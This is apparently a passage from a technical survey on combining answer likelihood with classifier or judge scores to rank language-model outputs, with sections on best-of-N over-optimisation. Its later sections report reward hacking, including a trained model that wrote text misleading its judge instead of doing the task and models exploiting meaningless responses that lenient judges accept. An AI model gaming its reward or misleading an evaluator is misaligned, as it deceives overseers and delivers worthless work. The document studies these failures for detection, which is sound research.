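Xie and colleagues also found that the verdict separated right solutions from wrong ones better than likelihood did, even though it did worse alone in the search. The comparison of right and wrong solutions pooled finished solutions to different questions, while the search requires choosing among continuations of the same solution. As with the shift c(x), a score can be good at one of these tasks and worse at the other. The verdict's characteristic mistakes in the examples include a reduced score for a correct program because of poorly chosen variable names, and high scores for a plausible argument that ended in the wrong answer.

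The gains grew with the number of steps. The full method beat ordinary decoding by 5.5 points on GSM8K problems with fewer than seven steps and by 9.8 points on those with nine or more. On StrategyQA's yes/no questions, about 60% of the improvement came from the longest 15% of solutions. A search that checks each step has more chances to remove errors in longer solutions.

Multiplying an untuned likelihood by an untuned verdict doesn't always help. In the four Consensus Game results given earlier, the simple product changed accuracy by −0.5 to +2.7 points.

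### Do the scores make different mistakes?

A gain in accuracy is indirect evidence that two scores complement each other. Some studies look at the mistakes themselves.

*Semantic vs. Structural Signals* (Fedrushkov, He and colleagues, 2026) compared likelihood, measured as the log-probability of the code given the task, with scores from prompted judges on HumanEval-X, a set of programming tasks in several languages. The judges, especially the larger ones, did well on programs that language models had written, but they failed to distinguish correct solutions from copies with a minimal change. Likelihood was weaker on the model-written programs but consistently scored the original solution higher than the altered copy.

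This makes sense if a judge's score depends mainly on whether a program seems to do what the task asks. Changing "<" to "<=" doesn't affect that impression, but the new symbol may be improbable given the surrounding code. However, the result may overstate how well likelihood works. The original solutions are public, and a model trained on them would assign their exact wording a higher probability than any altered version.

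It is also unclear how much of this sensitivity would remain in a weighted sum. The original and the altered copy are nearly identical, so the comparison depends on one improbable token. But two independently written programs differ in hundreds of tokens, and ordinary differences in style can easily outweigh one wrong symbol.

#### How strongly the scores agree

The formula for the best weights needs the correlation between the scores among right answers and among wrong answers. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, measured exactly this for short answers. They compared the log-odds of an answer's first token with the log-odds of "Yes" when they asked the same model whether the answer was correct. The table shows the correlations for Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, before any extra training:

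| Task | All answers | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a category (a bee is an insect) | 0.764 | 0.548 | 0.451 |
| Finding a synonym in context | 0.584 | 0.328 | 0.365 |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | – | 0.061 | – |
| Trivia questions | – | 0.194 | – |

The last two datasets contain only right answers. In the first two, the scores correlate much more strongly across all answers than within the right or wrong answers alone, as expected when both scores are fairly accurate.

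The normal model from the previous section gives likelihood a positive weight only if its AUROC is high enough. On the category task, where the verdict's AUROC was 0.970 and the correlation between the two scores within each group was about 0.5, likelihood would need an AUROC above about 0.83. On the synonym task, where the verdict's AUROC was 0.861 and the correlation was about 0.35, it would need an AUROC above only about 0.65.

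The estimate is rough because the correlations pool answers to different prompts and use only the first token. But it shows that a strong classifier can make a fairly good likelihood score redundant, even when the two scores are far from identical.

*RankAlign* trains a model's verdicts to rank answers in the same order as its likelihoods. On the category task, this raised the correlation between the two scores to 0.875 among right answers and 0.890 among wrong ones, while the verdict's AUROC fell slightly, from 0.970 to 0.935. Because the scores agree more but are no more accurate, adding them helps much less after this kind of training.

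#### A winner that changes with the task

Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested whether a model's verdict on its own answer predicts correctness better than the answer's likelihood does. Five small open models answered multiple-choice questions by selecting the option with the highest mean log-probability. Phalod then asked each model whether its answer was right and used the probability it assigned to "True" as its verdict, without any fine-tuning.

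The likelihood signals were also probabilities. Phalod converted the scores of all the options to shares that add up to 1, and used the share of the chosen option. The table shows the AUROC of each signal on ARC-Challenge, the harder science questions, and on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions:

| Model | ARC: mean | ARC: sum | ARC: verdict | TruthfulQA: mean | TruthfulQA: sum | TruthfulQA: verdict |
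|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.557 | 0.693 | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.634 | 0.548 |
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.693 | 0.759 | 0.590 | 0.659 | 0.608 |
| TinyLlama, 1.1B | 0.484 | 0.537 | 0.525 | 0.562 | 0.503 | 0.363 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 8B | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.463 | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.494 |

For the two Qwen models and Phi-2, the verdict was the best signal on the science questions but was worse than the summed log-probability on the misconceptions. The comparison with the sum is imperfect because the sum sometimes selects a different answer, and Phalod scored the sum on the answers it selected. Even so, a weight that suits one of these datasets would probably be wrong for the other.

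If the larger Qwen model gave only its highest-scoring answers and at most 10% of them could be wrong, it could answer 46.3% of the science test's questions using the verdict, 33.4% using the sum and 0.9% using the mean. On TruthfulQA, it could answer 0.3%, 11.8% and 0.4% of the questions, respectively.

A likely reason is that a model that has learned a misconception will both generate it and rate it as correct. Phalod offers a similar interpretation but stresses that the two tests differ in many other ways. TinyLlama's verdict was worse than chance on TruthfulQA, with an AUROC of 0.363, so adding it with a positive weight could make the combined score substantially worse.

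The wording of the verification prompt also mattered. On TruthfulQA, changing it raised the AUROC of the smaller Qwen model's verdict from 0.548 to 0.620. The verdict had scored below the mean log-probability and now scored slightly above it.

#### A weak score that still helps

*Circe* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest example of a weak likelihood score improving a stronger score when the two are combined. Its method needs no trained classifier and combines likelihood with two signals from inside the network. In the network, attention moves information between tokens, and feed-forward layers then process each token separately. The first signal measures whether the changes made by these two steps point in the same direction. The second measures how far the network's internal representation of the answer moves from layer to layer and how much it changes direction.

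The combined score is a weighted average of the internal score and a likelihood term, 1 / (1 − L), which is 0.52 when L is −0.92. Maths, reasoning, general knowledge and reading each have their own weights, chosen using a fifth of the questions in each benchmark as development data.

Averaged over five models and six benchmarks, the AUROC was:

| Signals | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Likelihood alone | 0.595 |
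| Both internal signals, without likelihood | 0.689 |
| All three | 0.718 |

Likelihood was the weakest signal by itself, but removing it from the full score lowered the AUROC by 0.029, slightly more than removing either internal signal did. The normal model from the previous section predicts an AUROC of about 0.708 for two uncorrelated scores with AUROCs of 0.689 and 0.595. The actual result was a little higher, so the likelihood and the internal signals seem to fail on largely different answers. This is only a rough check, because the figures are averages over many datasets.

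The weight on likelihood was 0.05 to 0.07 in three areas and 0.21 for general knowledge. Even these small weights can change the order of the answers, because likelihood varies more than the internal signals, which the formula compresses into a narrow range. Accuracy at separating right from wrong answers changed smoothly with the weights. In each area, it stayed nearly level across a broad range of weights and dropped markedly as the weight on likelihood approached 1.

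A trained classifier might not benefit as much. A classifier built from a language model can learn to use how natural an answer sounds, and if it does, it may already capture much of the information in the likelihood score.

### What the same computation buys elsewhere

The likelihood score takes almost no extra computation when it comes from the model that wrote the answer, because that model computes token probabilities as it writes. A separate judge model needs one pass over the text, as does a classifier that outputs a score directly. Generating more candidate answers or writing out reasoning about each one takes more computation.

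Nearly all of the extra computation in Xie and colleagues' step-by-step search comes from sampling and judging many steps. On GSM8K, the search used about 27,700 tokens per problem to produce a single solution, with 80.2% accuracy. A majority vote over independent solutions reached 80.4% with about 7,400 tokens. Keeping several solutions from the search and voting among them raised accuracy to 85.5% but used 550,000 tokens.

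A version of the search that used less computation compared better with voting. With Llama 2, the search scored 46.1% on GSM8K using 12,600 tokens, while voting scored 41.8% using a similar number, 13,900. On two tests of common sense, voting was ahead by 0.4 points when both methods used the same amount of computation. In these tests, combining the scores was therefore worthwhile for long calculations but not for short arguments.

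The *GRACE* results are similarly mixed. The weighted sum beat majority voting in four of the six settings, but voting did better with LLaMA on GSM8K and SVAMP. The two methods can also be combined by using the sum to guide the writing of each solution and then taking a vote among the results. On GSM8K with LLaMA, this combination reached 30.9% accuracy, compared with 20.7% for ordinary voting.

Hassid and colleagues found that, given the same running time, one greedy answer from a larger Code Llama model consistently beat the answer selected by likelihood from many generated by the smallest. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, took about 14 times as long per program as the smallest. When unit tests were used to select the answer instead, the smaller models beat the larger ones by up to 15%. The smaller models' candidates therefore often included correct programs that selection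 by likelihood missed.

#### Voting plus a classifier

For questions with short final answers, a vote among sampled solutions can replace the likelihood score. The share of solutions that end in "42" estimates the total probability that the model arrives at 42, by any route and in any wording. The likelihood of a single solution covers only one route, so it is affected by the split among valid wordings described earlier. Voting avoids this problem but takes more compute, because the model has to generate multiple solutions.

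Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, in *Weak Discriminative Verification Enables Strong Test-time Scaling*, combine the vote with a trained classifier. They sample N solutions, group them by final answer and score each group as

average classifier score − α · √(ln N / (n + 1))

where n is the number of solutions in the group. The square root is a penalty for rare answers. With N = 32 and α = 1, an answer that appears once needs an average classifier score about 0.76 higher than one that appears ten times. Between ten appearances and twenty, the difference is only about 0.16. A large α makes the method a majority vote, and α = 0 leaves only the average classifier score. They found that α = 1 worked well in practice.

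The classifier has 7 billion parameters and outputs a number through a scoring layer. Its loss compares right with wrong solutions to the same problem, and its training data covers 11,670 problems with solutions from ten language models. In the tests, a single DeepSeek reasoning model with 32 billion parameters wrote all the solutions. The table shows accuracy with 32 solutions per question:

| Method | AIME 2024 (maths competition) | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA (hard science) |
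|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 67.0 | 52.0 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Majority vote | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Highest classifier score | 79.3 | 62.7 | 67.4 | 65.1 |
| Vote and classifier | 86.5 | 70.2 | 68.0 | 66.2 |

The combination was best on all four tests. On the two competitions, the classifier alone did worse than voting but still improved the vote, as the weak likelihood score did in *Circe*. In one worked example, which resembles the planet question, the most common answer was 115, the classifier scored 250 highest, and the combined score was highest for 113, the correct answer.

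The margins on AIME are less certain than the stated 95% intervals of about ±0.5 points suggest, because those intervals are calculated as if repeated solutions to the same problem were independent trials. Each year's AIME has just 30 problems, so a lead of 3 or 4 points amounts to about one problem. The combination led the better single method by 1.1 points on GPQA and 0.6 points on LiveBench Math, which both have more questions.

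The classifier added less than 1.5% to the compute used to generate the solutions, so the gain of about one point is easy to justify when a system already samples many solutions. If it samples them only for the vote, the added compute includes generating all 32.

#### Judges that reason first

A judge that writes out its reasoning can catch errors that a single-pass classifier misses, as in the cable-bill example from Zhang and colleagues, but it may have to generate as much text as the model it checks. If it examines each of 32 solutions twice, the system generates 32 · (1 + 2) = 96 long texts instead of 32.

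Montgomery and colleagues cite results by Singhi and colleagues in which reasoning judges needed up to eight times as much computation as majority voting to match it, and gained only 3.8% over it with 128 times as much. In Montgomery and colleagues' own tests on AIME 2025, combining the vote with a single-pass classifier beat a similar combination with a reasoning judge for most practical compute budgets.

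These comparisons use questions with short answers that a program can group and count. Sampled essays or explanations rarely match each other, so a plain vote can't choose among them. A reasoning judge or a combination of likelihood and classifier scores can still rate them. Voting is therefore the baseline to beat only where answers can be counted.

### Comparisons these studies leave out

The most direct test would train a yes/no classifier on the correctness of complete free-form answers, tune the weight α on separate questions, and report results for likelihood alone, the classifier alone and their sum. None of these studies does all of this. Vassertail and Levy tuned the weight but predicted BLEU rather than correctness. *LEVER* uses a correctness classifier but does not tune the weights. *GRACE* scores single steps and trains with a different loss, and *Circe* has no trained classifier.

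These experiments also don't test whether likelihood adds anything to a vote and a classifier together. The gain could be close to zero, since the vote already estimates the model's probability of giving each final answer. Testing this would take little extra work, because a developer who has sampled the solutions only needs to save their token probabilities. It would also show what happens to the average likelihood when a solution contains thousands of reasoning tokens, most of them easy to predict.

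Another open question is which likelihood to use. The studies that report a gain from the sum take likelihood from the model that wrote the answers, although Hassid and colleagues found that larger judges ranked programs better. These studies also use plain likelihood, without subtracting the answer's probability under a generic prompt or a request for a wrong answer. Such subtractions raised the AUROC of likelihood alone in the experiments described earlier, but they could improve the sum much less if they remove errors that a classifier would have caught anyway.

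## Selecting from many samples and training against the score

A combined score can work well on ordinary answers and still fail when a system searches for the answers that maximise it. Each score reflects both the answer's quality and some error, so picking the highest scorer favours good answers but also answers whose scores are too high. The bias towards overrated answers grows with the number of candidates. Researchers call this problem over-optimisation or reward hacking.

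Suppose that 30% of a model's answers are right, 69% are wrong and get low scores, and the remaining 1% are wrong but score higher than any right answer. In an ordinary test this score looks excellent, because a right answer outranks a wrong one 69 times out of 70, an AUROC of 0.986. With N candidates, the chance of at least one high-scoring wrong answer is 1 − 0.99ᴺ. The system picks a right answer only if there is no such candidate and at least one candidate is right, which has probability 0.99ᴺ − 0.69ᴺ:

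| Candidates (N) | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one high-scoring wrong answer (%) | 1.0 | 3.9 | 14.9 | 47.4 | 92.4 |
| System picks a right answer (%) | 30.0 | 73.4 | 84.9 | 52.6 | 7.6 |

Accuracy peaks at 88% with 10 candidates. With 256, it is far below the accuracy of a single random answer.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) found a milder version of this rise and fall on grade-school maths. As N grew, the reward model's scores for the chosen answers kept rising, but accuracy improved and then declined.

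In their analysis, best-of-N selection can turn an error that is small on average into a large one. An answer has only N chances to appear among the candidates, so selection can make it at most N times as likely as before. If the reward model's mean squared error on ordinary answers is ε², its mean squared error on the chosen answers can therefore be as high as N·ε², and the resulting loss of quality can grow like √(N·ε²). With a typical error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 and N = 100, √(N·ε²) is 0.5. This is a worst case. Another part of the loss shrinks as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer, so the best N balances the two parts.

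Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, are more positive about the method. They measure success by how often the chosen answer beats an ordinary one, and prove that best-of-N is optimal by this measure if N is well tuned, though too large an N still hurts performance.

The decline can start at a small N. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which 25% of the reward model's training labels were wrong, about the rate at which human annotators disagree. Quality fell once N exceeded 16. In the paper's own test with little training data, quality fell once N exceeded 32.

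A second score helps if it is low for some of the wrong answers that score highly on the first. If only a tenth of those answers also get a high combined score, their share drops from 1% to 0.1%. It then takes about ten times as many candidates to reach the same risk, which delays the failure but does not prevent it. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites the same result for groups of reward models, which reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

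### Why a likelihood term might help

There is a mathematical argument that likelihood is a particularly good second score. It starts from an objective that is common in reinforcement learning, where a model writes answers, gets a reward for each, and becomes more likely to write highly rewarded ones. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, give the usual form:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π, π_ref)

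Here π is the trained model's distribution over answers, π_ref is the distribution of a fixed reference model (usually the model before training), and r is the reward. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over answers drawn from π. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different, so a larger β keeps the trained model closer to the reference.

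The solution has a simple form. Define

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π, π\*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, when π = π\*. Taking logarithms gives

log π\*(y | x) = log π_ref(y | x) + r(x, y) / β − log Z(x)

Z(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so the ranking depends only on the log-likelihood plus a weighted reward. This sum gives the same ranking as a combined score with α = 1 / (1 + β), if the likelihood score is the total log-probability and r is the classifier term. With r = log p and β = 1, the sum is the earlier joint-probability formula.

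For example, suppose r is the classifier's probability that an answer is correct, β is 0.1, and the classifier gives a wrong answer 0.99 and a right one 0.80. The reward term favours the wrong answer by a factor of exp(0.19 / 0.1), or 6.7. The right answer still ranks higher if the reference model gives it more than 6.7 times the probability of the wrong one. Including the reference model's probability protects against strange answers that the model would almost never write, which are also the least likely to appear in the classifier's training data.

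The likelihood term does nothing to correct common mistakes. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, points out that when two outputs have the same reference probability, only the reward separates them, and it identifies reward hacking with the cases where the reward ranks them wrongly. When a misconception is so widespread that the model assigns it a higher probability than the truth, the likelihood term makes the error worse.

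### Where the argument breaks down

This derivation, like the joint-probability formula, requires the total log-probability, in this case under the reference model. L is instead a per-token average, often from a different judge, and both differences cause problems.

A 10-token answer with a total log-probability of −10 has an L of −1.0. Adding 30 tokens of predictable filler at −0.1 each lowers the total to −13, so the KL formula penalises the padding, but L rises to −0.325. If α is 0.5 and the classifier term is log p, that increase raises the combined score as much as raising the classifier score from 0.50 to 0.98 would. This bias of per-token averages is a nuisance in ordinary ranking, but a search can exploit it.

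The KL penalty keeps answers close to what the reference model writes, and the classifier's training examples often come from that same model. If a different model is used to score likelihood, it may give high scores to bland, generic text that is typical of its own training data but unlike anything the classifier was trained on.

If the candidates in best-of-N selection come from the reference model, probable answers already appear more often. To sample from π\*, a system should therefore choose among the candidates with weights proportional to exp(r / β), without a likelihood term. Adding log π_ref counts the likelihood twice. It may still improve the ranking, but the KL argument no longer justifies it.

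Huang and colleagues note that even the exact KL solution can fall short of the best achievable guarantee, whatever the value of β. They replace the exponential weight with one that is zero below a cutoff and rises linearly above it, so a few overrated answers gain less influence. In their maths experiment, accuracy with this weight stayed roughly level as N grew. However, Sriraman and Block observe that plain best-of-N with a well-tuned N mostly did better in practice than this more complicated method.

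### A direct test of adding likelihood

*Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) tested a weighted sum of a reward and the total log-probability. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model generated 128 responses to each instruction in three datasets. Five reward models each served in turn as the imperfect score, and a sixth was used to evaluate the selected responses. The researchers chose the weight using 1,000 development instructions per dataset.

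Adding likelihood did not beat plain best-of-N in any of the 15 combinations of dataset and reward model. Its win rate ranged from 13.9% to 50.0%, where 50% means no difference. The tuning always selected the smallest available weight, 0.0001.

Jinnai and colleagues report KL values between 627 and 5,870 for the 128 responses to one instruction, so even a weight of 0.0001 can separate the scores of two responses by 0.52. That may be enough to decide the ranking when the rewards have a narrow range. The list of weights didn't include zero, which would have reproduced plain best-of-N and guaranteed a 50% win rate. The experiment shows that the likelihood term didn't help at any weight tried, but the very low win rates partly reflect the choice of weights.

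Ichihara and colleagues attribute part of the problem to length, since the total log-probability favours short responses. A term that simply penalised short responses did better, with win rates from 49.9% to 54.8%. Averaging the log-probability over tokens would also have reduced the bias, but would have encouraged padding.

Another option is to measure how similar a response is to the other candidates. A probability calculation treats "Yes I will do it" and "Yes I'll do it" as unrelated strings, even though they mean the same thing. In the same experiment, win rates with an added similarity term ranged from 49.0% to 62.2%. The best result came with a reward model whose correlation with the final judge was only 0.09. With that reward model, random choice also beat best-of-N, with a win rate of 52.7%, so limiting the reward model's influence in almost any way would have helped.

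### Training against a judge

Training optimizes the score more strongly than best-of-N selection does. Picking the best of 64 samples can make an answer at most 64 times as likely, but hundreds of training steps can turn a rare trick for raising the score into the model's usual response.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the "gold-standard" judge to mark answers from 0 to 9, and fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to predict those marks. They then trained three language models against the small judges for up to 1,200 steps. The reward was the average mark implied by the small judge's token probabilities, so the judges that didn't reason first worked much like a classifier with ten classes. After training, the large judge marked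 the models' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

Most models trained against these non-reasoning judges eventually received the top score of 9 from their training judge, while their scores from the large judge fell. This happened with training judges of every size, but when the training judge was larger, the large judge's scores peaked higher and began to fall later.

The researchers also tried the KL penalty with their largest non-reasoning judge, at weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, but none prevented the decline. A large enough penalty would necessarily prevent it, but only by keeping the model from changing much.

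A judge's accuracy on existing answers poorly predicted whether models would learn to exploit it during training. With marking criteria written by the large judge, the 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the large judge was 89.7, where 100 is perfect, but models trained against the smaller judge still exploited it. A 4-billion-parameter judge that had learned to imitate the large judge's reasoning had lower agreement, at 85.9, but the large judge gave high marks to models trained against it.

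Those high marks were misleading too. One of these models had learned to write text that misled the judge about what a good answer would be, instead of doing the tasks. The same model scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of a public benchmark that used a different judge, ahead of several much stronger models. A judge that reasons can therefore fail in a way that a second judge doesn't detect.

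#### Which weakness comes first

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* offers a way to predict the first failure. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied judges that compare a maths answer with a reference and accept or reject it. They listed 14 kinds of empty or meaningless response that some judges accept, and defined each one's exposure as

exposure = answers per step × share of this kind × judge's acceptance rate

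With 256 answers per training step, a response that makes up 2% of them and passes 60% of the time is rewarded about three times per step.

The experiment comprised 36 training runs with seven judges. In the 12 runs where the model exploited its judge, the first kind of response to take hold always had the highest exposure, but it had the highest acceptance rate in only 6. For one pair of judges, the model again exploited the one with higher static accuracy more often. On hard problems, it exploited the judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs and the judge with 93.3% accuracy in one.

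Among runs whose starting models had practised the meaningless responses, exploitation occurred in 12 of the 21 on hard problems and none of the 12 on easier ones. The training method compares answers to the same problem, so a trick is rewarded most when few honest answers succeed. The practice was necessary, since without it only 19 of 174,760 responses were of these kinds and the three control runs showed no exploitation. The experiment is better evidence about which weakness a model will find first than about how often this happens in normal training.

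The reference model has to stay fixed because, if L came from the model being trained, a trick would gain likelihood as the model used it more often, and the likelihood term would start to reward it.

### Rewarding the likelihood of a reference answer

Likelihood is safer as a reward when the text it scores is fixed. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) had models write out their reasoning, then rewarded them according to the probability they gave a known correct answer after that reasoning. A model can't raise this reward by padding its answer, because its own answer isn't scored. Dividing by length is also harmless, since the correct answer's length is fixed.

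They trained two models with 3 billion parameters on two sets of maths problems with short answers. The table shows the percentage solved when the model always chose its most probable next token:

| Model and problems | Reward for a correct answer | Log-probability | Mean log-probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, MATH | 42.7 | 43.3 | 43.7 | 44.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, MATH | 55.9 | 56.8 | 56.1 | 56.5 |
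| Llama 3.2, DeepScaleR | 28.6 | 32.4 | 32.2 | 31.8 |
| Qwen 2.5, DeepScaleR | 38.3 | 37.9 | 38.1 | 38.7 |

The likelihood rewards did about as well as rewards based on checking answers, and better for Llama on DeepScaleR. Each figure averages only two runs, though. When the models sampled tokens at random, the log-probability rewards did worse. On MATH, for instance, Llama solved 34.7% of problems with the log-probability reward and 41.4% with the ordinary reward.

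On long answers, plain probability was too close to zero for the models to learn much from it. They did learn from log-probability, but they almost stopped reasoning. On mathematical proofs, Llama's reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to 9, and it predicted the reference proofs no better than a model trained on them without reasoning. Forcing the reasoning to stay long made the results worse. Tang and colleagues had earlier used a related reward to beat a model trained without reasoning on proofs, but Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that this took roughly ten times as much training.

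These results don't support training on L itself, which scores the model's own answer. Kwiatkowski and colleagues cite earlier work in which rewarding a model for its own confidence, with no reference answer, tended to cause reward hacking or reduce variety.

### Checks before and during use

The most useful check is to label the winners. In the example at the start of this section, a random sample of 200 answers would contain about two high-scoring wrong ones, which are easy to dismiss as noise. Among 200 winners chosen from 64 candidates each, about 95 would be high-scoring wrong answers. The developer can draw 64 candidates per question once, use subsets for smaller values of N, and label the winner at each size. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines the problem as the true reward falling while the score continues to rise, which is the pattern to look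 for in these labels.

At regular intervals during training, people or a program that checks answers should supply the correctness labels. A second language model is a weaker check because it may accept the same wrong answers as the scorer.

Plotting L and the classifier score separately helps to find the cause. If the classifier score rises while L falls sharply, the search is probably finding unusual answers that the classifier overrates. If L rises and the classifier score barely moves, the answers may be getting blander or more padded. Plotting average length as well helps to detect padding, which can raise L without changing the content.

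The developer should choose α using the same N that the system will use. With four candidates per question, about 8 of the 200 development questions in the example would include a high-scoring wrong answer, which is too few to show how much weight the classifier can safely have. With 64 candidates, about 95 questions would include one.
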